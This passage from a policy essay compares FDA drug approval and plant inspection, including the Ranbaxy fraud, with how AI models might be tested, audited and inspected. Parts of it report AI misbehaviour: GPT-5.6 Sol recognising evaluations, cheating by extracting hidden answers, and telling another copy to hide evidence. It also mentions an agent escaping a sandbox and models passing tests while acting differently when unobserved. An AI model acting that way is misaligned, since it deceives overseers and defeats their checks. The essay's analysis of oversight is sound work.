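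Before anyone sees the results, the company must also choose its main endpoint, the outcome used to judge whether the drug worked. If it measured 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, and each had a 5% chance of looking like a success, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. The company could then claim it had cared about that outcome all along.

The smaller the drug's effect, the more patients the company needs in its trial. If 30% of patients recover without the drug and 50% with it, a trial with about 90 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug raises recovery only to 40%, the trial needs about 350 in each group. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect. When a trial has low power, its failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there isn't one.

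The regulator wants to know what the drug will do to future patients, but random assignment doesn't make the volunteers in a trial typical of those patients. The regulator can still generalise from them because pharmacies will sell the same molecule, human bodies respond to it in broadly the same way from one year to the next, and the label limits the drug to the condition the company studied. Antibiotics are a partial exception because old trial results become less reliable as bacteria evolve resistance, and people who misuse AI models can adapt much faster than bacteria.

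### Whether one pivotal trial is enough

For decades the FDA generally wanted two pivotal trials, the large late trials on which an approval mainly rests. One reason is that a useless drug with a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial has only a 1 in 1,600 chance of looking effective in two independent ones. A second trial can also expose a problem specific to the first, such as a badly run hospital.

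According to *One and Done*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn, the law has not required two trials since 1997. Congress that year allowed the FDA to rely on one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as laboratory findings on how the drug works. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one.

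On 18 February 2026, Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, and Vinay Prasad, another senior official, made a single pivotal trial the official default for most drugs in an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to BioPharma Dive, they argued that better technology lets the agency and companies concentrate on designing one high-quality trial. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA officials expressed concern about how the two men had developed and announced the policy. The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills suggested that the change might matter much less than it seemed, which fits Kaplan's figures.

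One pivotal trial is now usually enough, but only with supporting evidence. On 25 June the FDA published revised draft guidance that clarifies the need for this evidence and gives more detail on when the two together are enough. The agency accepted comments until 22 September, according to Mondaq's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance On Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*. By then both Makary and Prasad had left their posts.

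Makary and Prasad had insisted that uniQure run a new trial of its gene therapy for Huntington's disease, with sham surgery for the control group, before applying for approval. After they left, the FDA decided under Prasad's successor, Karim Mikhail, that the existing data, which compared treated patients with people outside the trial, were sufficient for a review (BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis on board with regulatory framework tailored to rare disease therapies*). The statute had not changed. If officials can disagree this much about drugs, an AI law that simply demanded "adequate evidence" would leave the standard of proof almost entirely to whoever ran the agency.

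### The evidence that AI developers offer

AI developers mostly rely on capability tests, in which the model attempts tasks of known difficulty. These tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they can't distinguish between new models once all of them score near the top. MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, was once the most widely used test for frontier models. An early model, GPT-2 XL, scored 32%, when guessing would have scored 25%. By 2024, Google's Gemini Ultra had scored 90%, about the same as human experts, according to figures in *Certified Safe*.

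In adversarial testing, often called red-teaming, people or other AI models try to make a model misbehave or get past its safeguards. If they succeed, the developer has proof of a weakness, but if they fail, the developer learns only that these testers didn't find one in the time they had.

Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous, or a harmless task that resembles it. Researchers give one group access to the model and compare its performance with that of a group without access. Such a study can have the features of a good drug trial, including random assignment and an endpoint chosen in advance. But these studies are slow and expensive, so researchers have run few of them.

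A developer can combine all of this evidence in a safety case, an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

### A randomized trial of AI help in the laboratory

The closest AI counterpart of a clinical trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could help beginners with the laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no relevant experience, mostly undergraduates, and paid them to attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous project. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

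An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which would normally block dangerous requests, were off. Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who scored their samples did not. Before the work began, the researchers registered their main endpoint, completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

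Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others, a gap just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures before getting stuck. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

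The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the sessions had ended, but before anyone working on the results knew which participants had used AI. They therefore couldn't have chosen a mark that favoured one group, which would be a concern in many studies that changed the pass mark this late.

The result does not prove that the models were no help. The researchers chose the trial's size expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6 (more than a doubling).

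This trial would therefore not have been enough for a developer required by law to show that its model gave novices no substantial help, or for a government required to show that it did. If a regulator wanted evidence that AI did not raise the completion rate from 6% to 8% or more, a trial with an 80% chance of providing it would need about 1,750 people in each group, by the usual formula. That is more than 20 times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited.

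The models were also out of date when the results appeared in February 2026, as all three companies had released newer ones by then. Most participants' work relied on systems from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only about two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, partly because tools built on top of a model can make it more useful. A drug's molecule, by contrast, does not change after its trial.

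A regulator could delay each release until a similar trial was complete, but that would take months even without recruitment problems. It could instead run occasional trials to find out how well cheaper tests predict what people can do in a real laboratory. The Cambridge trial suggests that the prediction would have been poor in 2025, since the same generation of models had outscored experts on some biology tests. A developer might reasonably cite this to argue that high test scores exaggerate the danger. But that argument would weaken with each new model until somebody repeated the trial.

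### How much a clean record can prove

Testing a model's safeguards is easier than testing laboratory novices, and the results can look much more impressive. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to get forbidden help from a model, and the model refuses every time. If the safeguards fail with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of no failures in 300 attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

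The same calculation shows that if a large number *n* of independent trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Tests with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 10 |

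A safeguard with a 1% failure rate might be tolerable if each user made only one attempt to get past it. But someone who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). So a determined person may be able to beat a safeguard in an afternoon even if it has passed 300 tests. Drug risk is different because patients don't keep taking a medicine to trigger a rare side effect.

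A developer with enough computing power could automate three million tests, at least where another program can judge the answers. But the 3/*n* rule also requires the tests to be independent of one another and to resemble the attempts that real users will make, which is much harder to achieve than running enough tests.

### Where the inference breaks down

A failure rate measured before release describes the testers' attempts, and real attackers will make different ones. Testing three million rewordings of the same request may reveal little more than testing a few hundred. Attackers also search for the requests that get past the safeguards, and they copy from each other. If one phrasing in 10 million always worked, three million random tests would have a 74% chance of missing it. But once somebody found it and posted it online, anyone could use it until the developer blocked it.

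A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In a drug trial, researchers keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting, because the knowledge could change the results. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the model often reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also reported incidents to METR, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

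METR found the model's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices cheating would probably also notice worse things. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Fewer side effects in a drug trial are good news, but a clean result for an AI model could mean either that it is safe or that it behaves well when it recognises a test, and a regulator can't find out which by repeating the same test. METR thinks settling the question requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide.

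Capability tests have a related weakness. A model that fails a task may be incapable of it, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability, and when it is incomplete, tests underestimate the model. This does little harm when a company wants to show that its product is useful, but it makes the model look safer than it is when the company wants to show that it is too weak to be dangerous. In the Cambridge trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, so more skilled users might have got more help.

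METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how badly a capability test can go wrong. METR uses a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

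- about 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure;
- about 71 hours if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400 hours;
- more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

METR considers none of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest is far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. If a law had required stricter safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, whether they applied to GPT-5.6 Sol would have depended on how evaluators scored the cheating.

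A regulator could prevent that dispute by fixing the scoring rule in advance, as drug companies fix an endpoint, but it would still have to choose a sensible rule. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable in a test of honest programming but odd in a test of dangerous abilities, since breaking into the test environment is itself a kind of hacking. And discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

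METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities. This judgment was sensible, but much of the evidence came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR says OpenAI's review led to no changes that METR considered problematic. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

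### Harms with no known rate

Testers can miss a kind of failure because they never thought to look for it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described a model that could work on difficult problems for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited use. The company did the right thing, but its original tests would have been a poor basis for approving the model.

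Carpenter and Ezell use the term "deep ambiguity" for situations like this, in which nobody can list all the possible outcomes. A bigger trial will narrow the estimate of a known risk, but a trial of any size will miss a harm that nobody is measuring.

Even a harm that everyone has thought of may have no known base rate. If three people in a drug trial have heart attacks, reviewers can compare that with how often similar people have heart attacks without the drug. They have no such figure for a pandemic that someone started with the help of AI. Three years without a catastrophe would only put an upper bound of about 63% on the yearly risk, and even that assumes the models were equally dangerous in all three years.

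Drugs have caused unexpected harms too. Nobody at Merrell had listed shortened limbs as a likely effect of thalidomide. Drug trials cope with such surprises fairly well because doctors record whatever goes wrong with their patients, expected or not. A staged release of an AI model could work similarly for harms that are small at first and easy to notice. It would help much less with a very rare and very large harm, because the first case might be the catastrophe the regulator was meant to prevent.

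### What a safety case can add

If no single test can prove an AI model safe, a developer may still be able to make a convincing argument from several kinds of evidence. The FDA already accepts something like this when it approves a drug on one trial plus confirmatory evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries, which go further than the FDA, have long used safety cases to justify putting a system into service. Anthropic says an ideal safety case for AI would end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but thinks a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible. A complete safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

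Combining safeguards seems to reduce the number of tests a developer needs. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests, a separate monitor catches requests that the model should have refused, and identity checks keep out most of the people who would make them. If each safeguard fails at most 1% of the time and they fail independently, all three fail together at most once in a million attempts. The developer could support each 1% figure with 300 tests that produce no failures, so about 900 tests would appear to support a claim that would otherwise require three million.

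The weak point is the assumption that the safeguards fail independently. If someone with a real university account disguises a dangerous request as coursework, the disguise might get past all three safeguards at once. If this worked once in 1,000 attempts, the system would fail at least that often, which is a thousand times more often than the safety case claimed. The developer was trying to avoid testing the whole system three million times, but it would have to do so to show directly that no shared weakness causes more than one failure in a million attempts.

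On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, but OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The company's initial guidelines cover training data, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they don't cover using a model inside the company or releasing it to customers. The guidelines would therefore not by themselves support an application for approval.

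Some of the guidelines deal directly with the problems above. Developers would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds beyond which this would block further progress. Such a threshold is a kind of endpoint fixed in advance, though somebody would still have to decide how much recognition is too much. A developer could also game the threshold by training the model until it stopped mentioning tests in its reasoning. OpenAI's guidelines reduce this danger by hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model. METR had praised OpenAI for not training against that reasoning.

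The attack on Hugging Face offers a reasonable way to judge the proposal. A safety case for those tests would probably have claimed that the agents could not reach outside systems or work together. That claim would have been false, and a well-written document could have made it too convincing. But it would have given a reviewer something specific to check. OpenAI's guidelines now call for using partly trained versions of the models to repeatedly attack the sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models train. Those attacks might have exposed the weakness in July, if the attacking model had found the same way out and hadn't hidden it.

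By November OpenAI had added safety cases to its own process and required models to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and then to release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company combines several layers of protection because it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. But OpenAI writes the safety cases, and its own staff and board committee review them. Such safety cases may improve the company's decisions without giving outsiders much reason to trust those decisions.

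Around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set level of capability. The company favours measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). This makes the values a poor trigger for a legal duty. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

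The methods are also still immature. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) described them as at an early stage and said nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of more dangerous future systems. It added that regulators would need the capacity to review the arguments. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues were still calling for a rethink of the foundations.

Congress dealt with a similar weakness in drug applications by specifying what they must contain. The company writes the application and argues for approval, but argument alone isn't enough because the statute requires controlled experiments. An AI law could accept safety cases on similar terms. It could require developers to fix their scoring rules before testing, including how they would count cheating, and to report how often the model recognised that it was being tested. It could also require that testers not chosen by the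 developer attack all the safeguards together. If any of this were missing, the regulator could refuse the application without having to show that the model was dangerous.

Such a law would work best for narrow claims, because a reviewer can look for their weak points and ask for another experiment. One example is the claim that a model with its safeguards in place gives an amateur no substantial help in making a biological weapon.

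## How the FDA inspects manufacturers

The company that wants a drug approved supplies nearly everything in the application. FDA reviewers can look for gaps and contradictions, but they can't tell from the document alone whether anyone ran the tests it describes. A regulator reading an AI developer's safety case would have the same problem. The FDA addresses it by sending inspectors to factories and laboratories, where they can compare the application with the original records and watch people work.

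### Why a successful trial is not enough

Trial results apply to later batches, often made on larger equipment, only if the company keeps making the same drug. Testing the finished tablets isn't enough to establish this, because many tests destroy the tablet and the company can test only a small sample. If 1% of the tablets in a huge batch were defective, there would be a 74% chance that a random sample of 30 contained no defective ones. The FDA therefore also regulates how companies make drugs, through its rules on good manufacturing practice. Among other things, companies must keep equipment clean, record how they make each batch, investigate unexpected results and check how long the drug lasts in storage.

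A drug is legally "adulterated" if its manufacturer breaks these rules, even if nobody finds anything wrong with the tablets. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), a magazine investigation, describes how a laboratory in New Jersey complies. Its staff record results in black ink and verify them in red. They may not use correction fluid or throw away any data, and invalidating a test result triggers an inspection.

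### The power to enter

Section 704 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 374) gives the FDA its power to inspect. After showing their credentials and giving the person in charge a written notice, inspectors may enter any place where a company makes, processes, packs or holds drugs or devices for interstate sale. They must come at reasonable times and inspect "within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner." For food inspections, reasonable limits typically mean that inspectors may examine only what is relevant to the purpose of the visit, according to Open Casebook, a collection of legal teaching materials.

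At drug and device plants, inspectors may examine everything that bears on whether the company is breaking the law, including records, files, processes and controls. The statute excludes:

- financial and pricing data;
- sales data, except records of shipments;
- personnel data, except the qualifications of technical and professional staff;
- research data, except certain data about drugs and devices that FDA rules require companies to report or make available.

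An inspector can ask whether a chemist was qualified to run a test, but not how much the company paid her. The exception for research data matters most for approval because it lets inspectors see the studies behind an application.

A provision from December 2022 confirms that inspectors can also visit sites where companies and their contractors run studies or keep the results. The people in charge must let inspectors copy records and use the electronic systems that hold the data. The FDA can require a drug or device maker to send records before a visit or instead of one, but it must explain why it wants them.

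Some makers of Class II and Class III devices can choose an outside inspector, instead of a federal employee, from a list of those the FDA has accredited. An accredited inspector must have no financial ties to the makers or sellers of FDA-regulated products and must keep records of how it is paid. The FDA periodically audits the inspector's work.

The original 1938 law made refusing an inspection a crime but also required inspectors to get the owner's permission. In 1952, in *United States v. Cardiff*, the Supreme Court threw out the conviction of an apple processor because the law had not given him fair warning of what was illegal. Congress removed the permission requirement the following year.

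Refusing an FDA inspection is now normally a misdemeanour that carries up to a year in prison, but the commercial consequences may be more serious. Since 2012, if a plant's owner delays, denies, limits or refuses an inspection, the drugs made there count as adulterated and the company can't lawfully sell them. Congress extended this rule to devices in 2017. Inspectors can ask a court for a warrant if an owner still won't let them in.

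### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Government inspectors therefore usually need a warrant to enter the private parts of a business without the owner's consent. Courts make an exception for industries the government regulates closely.

In *United States v. Biswell* (1972), the Supreme Court applied the exception to a gun dealer. It reasoned that anyone who enters such a business knows that officials will inspect the stock and records. The Court also thought inspections had to be frequent and unannounced to deter violations, and that a warrant requirement could easily undermine them. But in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), it refused to let workplace safety inspectors enter ordinary businesses without warrants, because the exception would then have covered most of the economy.

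*New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a junkyard that dismantled cars, set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without warrants must be necessary for that regulation to work.
3. The law must provide an adequate substitute for a warrant. It has to tell owners what inspections they can expect, and limit when, where and what officials may inspect.

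Section 704 partly meets the third condition by requiring written notice and limiting the time and scope of inspections. A federal appeals court applied the exception to drug manufacturing in *United States v. Jamieson-McKames Pharmaceuticals* (1981), relying partly on the industry's long history of federal regulation.

The Supreme Court has since been reluctant to add to the industries that can be inspected without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said it had recognised only four (liquor, guns, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. It also held that a hotel owner who refuses a demand for guest records must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before being punished. The case for inspecting a newly regulated industry without warrants would therefore be weaker than it is for drug manufacturing.

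### What happens at a pre-approval inspection

Before approving a drug, the FDA may inspect the plants named in the application. Its instructions to staff are in *Preapproval Inspections* (2026), compliance program 7346.832, which took effect on 10 August 2026. According to RAPS's *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections*, the program replaced a 2022 edition and clarifies when the agency can use alternatives to a visit.

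Within 60 days of receiving an application, reviewers normally decide whether to request an inspection. They consider how difficult the drug is to make, the plant's record, and whether they need to confirm that the data are reliable. Sometimes they can use a trusted foreign regulator's report, the company's records or a remote examination instead of visiting the plant.

If inspectors want to watch a new drug being made, the FDA aims to give the plant at least 60 days' notice so that it can adjust its production schedule. The agency may still inspect at any time.

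The first aim of an inspection is to find out whether the plant is ready for commercial production. Inspectors ask what went wrong while the company was developing the drug, whether it found the causes, and whether its manufacturing instructions will work at full scale. An unexplained difference between batches, or workers who work around the written procedure, would need further investigation.

Inspectors also check that the company makes the drug as the application describes. They compare equipment, ingredients, test methods and batch sizes with the application, especially for batches used in important trials. If the company changed how it makes the drug after the trials, the trial results may not apply to the drug it wants to sell.

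In the data integrity audit, inspectors trace selected figures in the application back to the original laboratory records. Suppose the application reports that a tablet contained 99% of the intended dose. An inspector can check that figure against the instrument's output, but also needs to see the other tests from the same session, because the company may have tested the tablet five times and reported only the best result.

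The instructions list many other warning signs, such as backdated tests and batches left out of storage studies because they might fail. If a company claims to have made three large batches but bought only enough of an ingredient for one, the other two may not exist. Inspectors should also consider whether a hidden subcontractor is making the drug.

The fourth objective is to assess the company's commitment to quality when it develops drugs. Inspectors look at whether managers provide enough resources and whether quality staff are involved early. This is the vaguest objective, and the FDA doesn't require inspectors to cover it on every visit. They also can't cite a company for weak commitment unless they can connect it to a breach of the manufacturing rules.

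### From observations to sanctions

If inspectors observe significant problems, they list them on Form 483 and give it to the company at the end of the visit. The form isn't the FDA's final decision that the company broke the law. If the company responds within 15 business days, the agency normally considers its response before deciding whether to send a warning letter.

After a pre-approval inspection, the lead inspector reports any concerns within two business days. The FDA then expects a recommendation to approve the application or withhold approval within 20 business days of the visit and before the application's review deadline. Grounds for withholding approval include misrepresenting data, failing to report bad results without explanation, being unable to make the drug at the proposed plant, and refusing an inspection. Staff can't recommend withholding approval solely because the company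 hasn't finished validating its process at full scale, but the company must finish this validation before it distributes the drug.

If the company corrects the problems, the FDA can change its assessment, sometimes after another visit. Otherwise, it can withhold approval until the company fixes the plant or chooses another one.

A plant that already supplies the US market can face further sanctions. The FDA may send a warning letter demanding corrections, which it normally publishes. It can put a foreign plant on an import alert, which lets officials detain the plant's products at the border without examining each shipment. If the plant is in the United States, the government can ask a court to order the company to stop violating the rules, or to authorize officials to seize the drugs.

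### What went wrong at Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy Laboratories was India's largest drugmaker and a major supplier of generic drugs to the United States. A generic company mainly has to show that it can make the same medicine as the original and that its version delivers a similar amount of the drug into the bloodstream. It doesn't have to repeat the original drug's large trials, so if it invents its own test results, there is no reliable evidence of what patients are taking.

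In August 2004, Ranbaxy's head of research, Rajinder Kumar, showed an engineer named Dinesh Thakur a letter from the World Health Organization. A contractor had tested Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs, and the results from different patients were identical. Kumar asked Thakur to check the data behind the company's other drugs, market by market.

Eban, who drew on more than 1,000 internal documents and on interviews with employees, reports that Thakur's team found Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products it had sold in Brazil since 2000. The company tested small research batches and told the FDA that they were the much larger batches the agency required. It sometimes used the brand-name drug in place of its own in comparison tests, so the results matched well. Thakur's staff also heard that company officials had forged a written procedure and left it overnight in a steam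 room to make it look old.

In late 2004, Kumar told a committee of Ranbaxy's board that the company had fabricated data on more than 200 products in over 40 countries. He asked for authority to withdraw the affected drugs, didn't get it and resigned. That December, FDA inspectors visited the company's plant at Paonta Sahib in northern India and found nothing wrong.

Thakur resigned the following April and wrote to the FDA under a false name in August 2005. The agency asked for urgent inspections but gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice. In January 2006, Thakur warned officials that senior managers had moved into the plants and were creating records for the inspectors to find.

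The inspectors spent five days at Paonta Sahib in February 2006. They knew from Thakur's information where to look, and they found problems despite the cover-up. Staff routinely discarded original data, and storage chambers held drug samples with no logbooks to identify them. The inspectors also took samples of Sotret, an acne drug, and found that it broke down long before its expiry date. Inspectors without Thakur's information had given the same plant a clean report 14 months earlier.

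The FDA was slow to act on what it had learned. The table draws on Eban's account and the FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*.

| Date | Event | Time since Thakur first wrote |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | Inspection finds serious faults at Paonta Sahib | 6 months |
| June 2006 | Warning letter; FDA stops considering new applications from the plant | 10 months |
| February 2007 | Investigators search Ranbaxy's US headquarters | 1½ years |
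| September 2008 | Import alert for the Paonta Sahib and Dewas plants | 3 years |
| February 2009 | FDA formally accuses the company of submitting false data from Paonta Sahib | 3½ years |
| January 2012 | Government files a court settlement requiring reforms | 6½ years |
| May 2013 | Guilty plea | 7¾ years |

The import alert covered 30 drugs, including 11 that the FDA had approved after Thakur first wrote to it. The agency approved an AIDS drug for children 10 days after a conference call with him. When he complained, an official replied that the FDA had approved the drug before he contacted the agency and could reverse the decision only with proof of fraud.

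Some of the delay was due to the burden of proof, because the FDA thought it needed evidence to remove Ranbaxy's drugs once they were on sale. In 2009, it used its Application Integrity Policy to stop reviewing applications that relied on data from the Paonta Sahib plant until Ranbaxy could show the data were reliable.

Under the 2012 court settlement, Ranbaxy had to hire outside experts to audit its plants and applications, and to withdraw any application that contained false data. The government had found backdated tests and results for samples that never existed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*.

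On 13 May 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to three felonies for breaking drug law and four for making false statements to the FDA. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* lists the company's admissions. Staff had tested some stored drugs on the same day or within a few days of each other instead of months apart, so the results showed little about how the drugs aged. They had kept samples awaiting testing in a refrigerator rather than at the required temperature and humidity. Ranbaxy also knew that a batch of Sotret had failed a test in January 2003 but kept distributing it in the United States for another 13 months.

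These admissions covered much less than Thakur had alleged. The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims without a court determining liability. Thakur received about $48.6 million as the whistleblower. Prosecutors did not charge any executives.

The $500 million Ranbaxy paid was then a record for a generic drug company, but it may not have been much of a deterrent. In November 2011, before the case ended, the FDA let Ranbaxy sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a widely used cholesterol drug, after the company moved production from a blacklisted Indian plant to an American one that wasn't under investigation. Sales reached $600 million in six months, though not all of that was profit.

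Like Ranbaxy, the American generic drugmaker Able Laboratories deceived inspectors for years. The FDA inspected the company seven times before approving its drugs and found no falsified data. The fraud emerged in 2005 after a whistleblower in the company's laboratory contacted the agency, according to McDowall in *Do You Understand FDA's Updated Approach to Pre-Approval Inspections*. The case prompted the FDA to rethink how it checks data. Inspectors are good at documenting a problem once they know where to look, but they may need an honest employee to tell them where that is.

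### Access to companies' own audits

Consultants hired to audit Paonta Sahib and Dewas also warned Ranbaxy's management in 2003 and 2005 that the plants were breaking the rules. When the FDA later asked for reports by another consultant, Ranbaxy claimed they were confidential, and in 2008 the government went to court to get them.

The FDA has long had a policy of not asking for drug companies' internal audits during routine inspections. It reasons that auditors will write more frankly if they don't expect the government to read their reports. This is a fair argument, but the policy can mean that inspectors spend a few days searching for faults the company already knows about.

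A rule that took effect on 2 February 2026 replaced most of the FDA's own quality requirements for medical device makers with an international standard, ISO 13485. The rule also ended an exemption that had let companies withhold their internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews from inspectors. It's too early to know whether auditors will become less candid as a result.

### How many plants the FDA inspects

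The FDA has a harder time inspecting foreign plants than domestic ones. In 2009, it inspected 40% of domestic drug plants but only 11% of foreign ones, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures that Eban cites. At that rate, it would visit a foreign plant about once every nine years on average. Foreign plants could also get weeks of notice before an inspection that lasted less than a week, while domestic inspections were unannounced and could last up to six weeks.

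The agency later inspected more foreign plants, but the COVID-19 pandemic stopped most visits. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2024 that the FDA had inspected 36% fewer drug plants in fiscal year 2023 than in 2019. The same year, the Associated Press found that about 2,000 plants, or 42% of those registered to make drugs for the US market, had not had a routine inspection since before the pandemic.

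In the spring of 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said the cuts would not affect inspectors, but some of the people who lost their jobs had arranged inspectors' travel and supported their work in other ways.

In May 2025, the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits to foreign plants. It was then doing about 12,000 domestic and 3,000 foreign inspections a year, counting food and other products as well as drugs. The agency said it found serious problems more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign companies usually had time to prepare. Unannounced visits would have made it harder for Ranbaxy's managers to prepare records for the inspectors, but would not have helped the inspectors work out which records to check.

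## What an inspector could check at an AI developer

The FDA inspects drug plants largely because the next batch may differ from the last. An AI developer, by contrast, trains a model once and then makes exact copies of the weights, so a test result for one copy holds for all of them.

An inspector can confirm that two copies of a model's weights match by using a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The inspector would calculate the hash of the weights that the testers used and compare it with the hash of the weights on the servers that answer customers. Ranbaxy passed off small research batches as much larger ones, but a developer could not pass off one set of weights as another if the inspector calculated both hashes.

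Developers often convert weights to less precise numbers to make a model cheaper to run, and this changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The regulator would have to test the converted version too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also suggests using statistical signatures of models to check that customers get the model auditors examined.

Even if the weights match, the product may differ, because a developer can connect a new software tool, relax a filter, or send some users' requests to another model at busy times. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift." Suppose a developer sends one request in 1,000 to an untested version. An inspector who made 3,000 random requests would have a 95% chance of reaching that version, but might not recognise that the answers came from it. Random requests to the public service would never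 reach a version made for a single customer.

The comparison with drugs also fails for manufacturing. A drug company can validate its process by showing that it reliably produces the right drug as long as conditions such as temperature and mixing time stay within set limits. An inspector who finds that the company kept to those limits has good reason to trust the batch. No known training procedure guarantees safe behaviour, so a developer could follow its written procedure perfectly and still produce a dangerous model. Inspectors can more usefully check whether a developer's evidence is genuine and whether the developer controls its models.

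### Records and systems to inspect

To check how a model was trained, inspectors would need training logs, samples of the data and the settings that determined what the model was rewarded for. They could look for signs that the developer had trained the model on the regulator's own test questions. A model trained to refuse those exact requests would pass the test but might still answer a reworded version. Inspectors could easily miss this, because they can't read a whole training set and the developer could leave a short extra training run out of the logs.

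**Inspectors could check whether the reported test results are complete.** A safety case might report that a model scored 20% on a test of laboratory knowledge, when the developer ran the test five times and reported only the lowest score. To check, inspectors would want to see the database in which staff record every experiment, including abandoned ones. Staff could still run a test that might make the model look unsafe outside the database, or pay a contractor to run it. But running a model uses computing power, so a test missing from the database may still appear in the computing logs.

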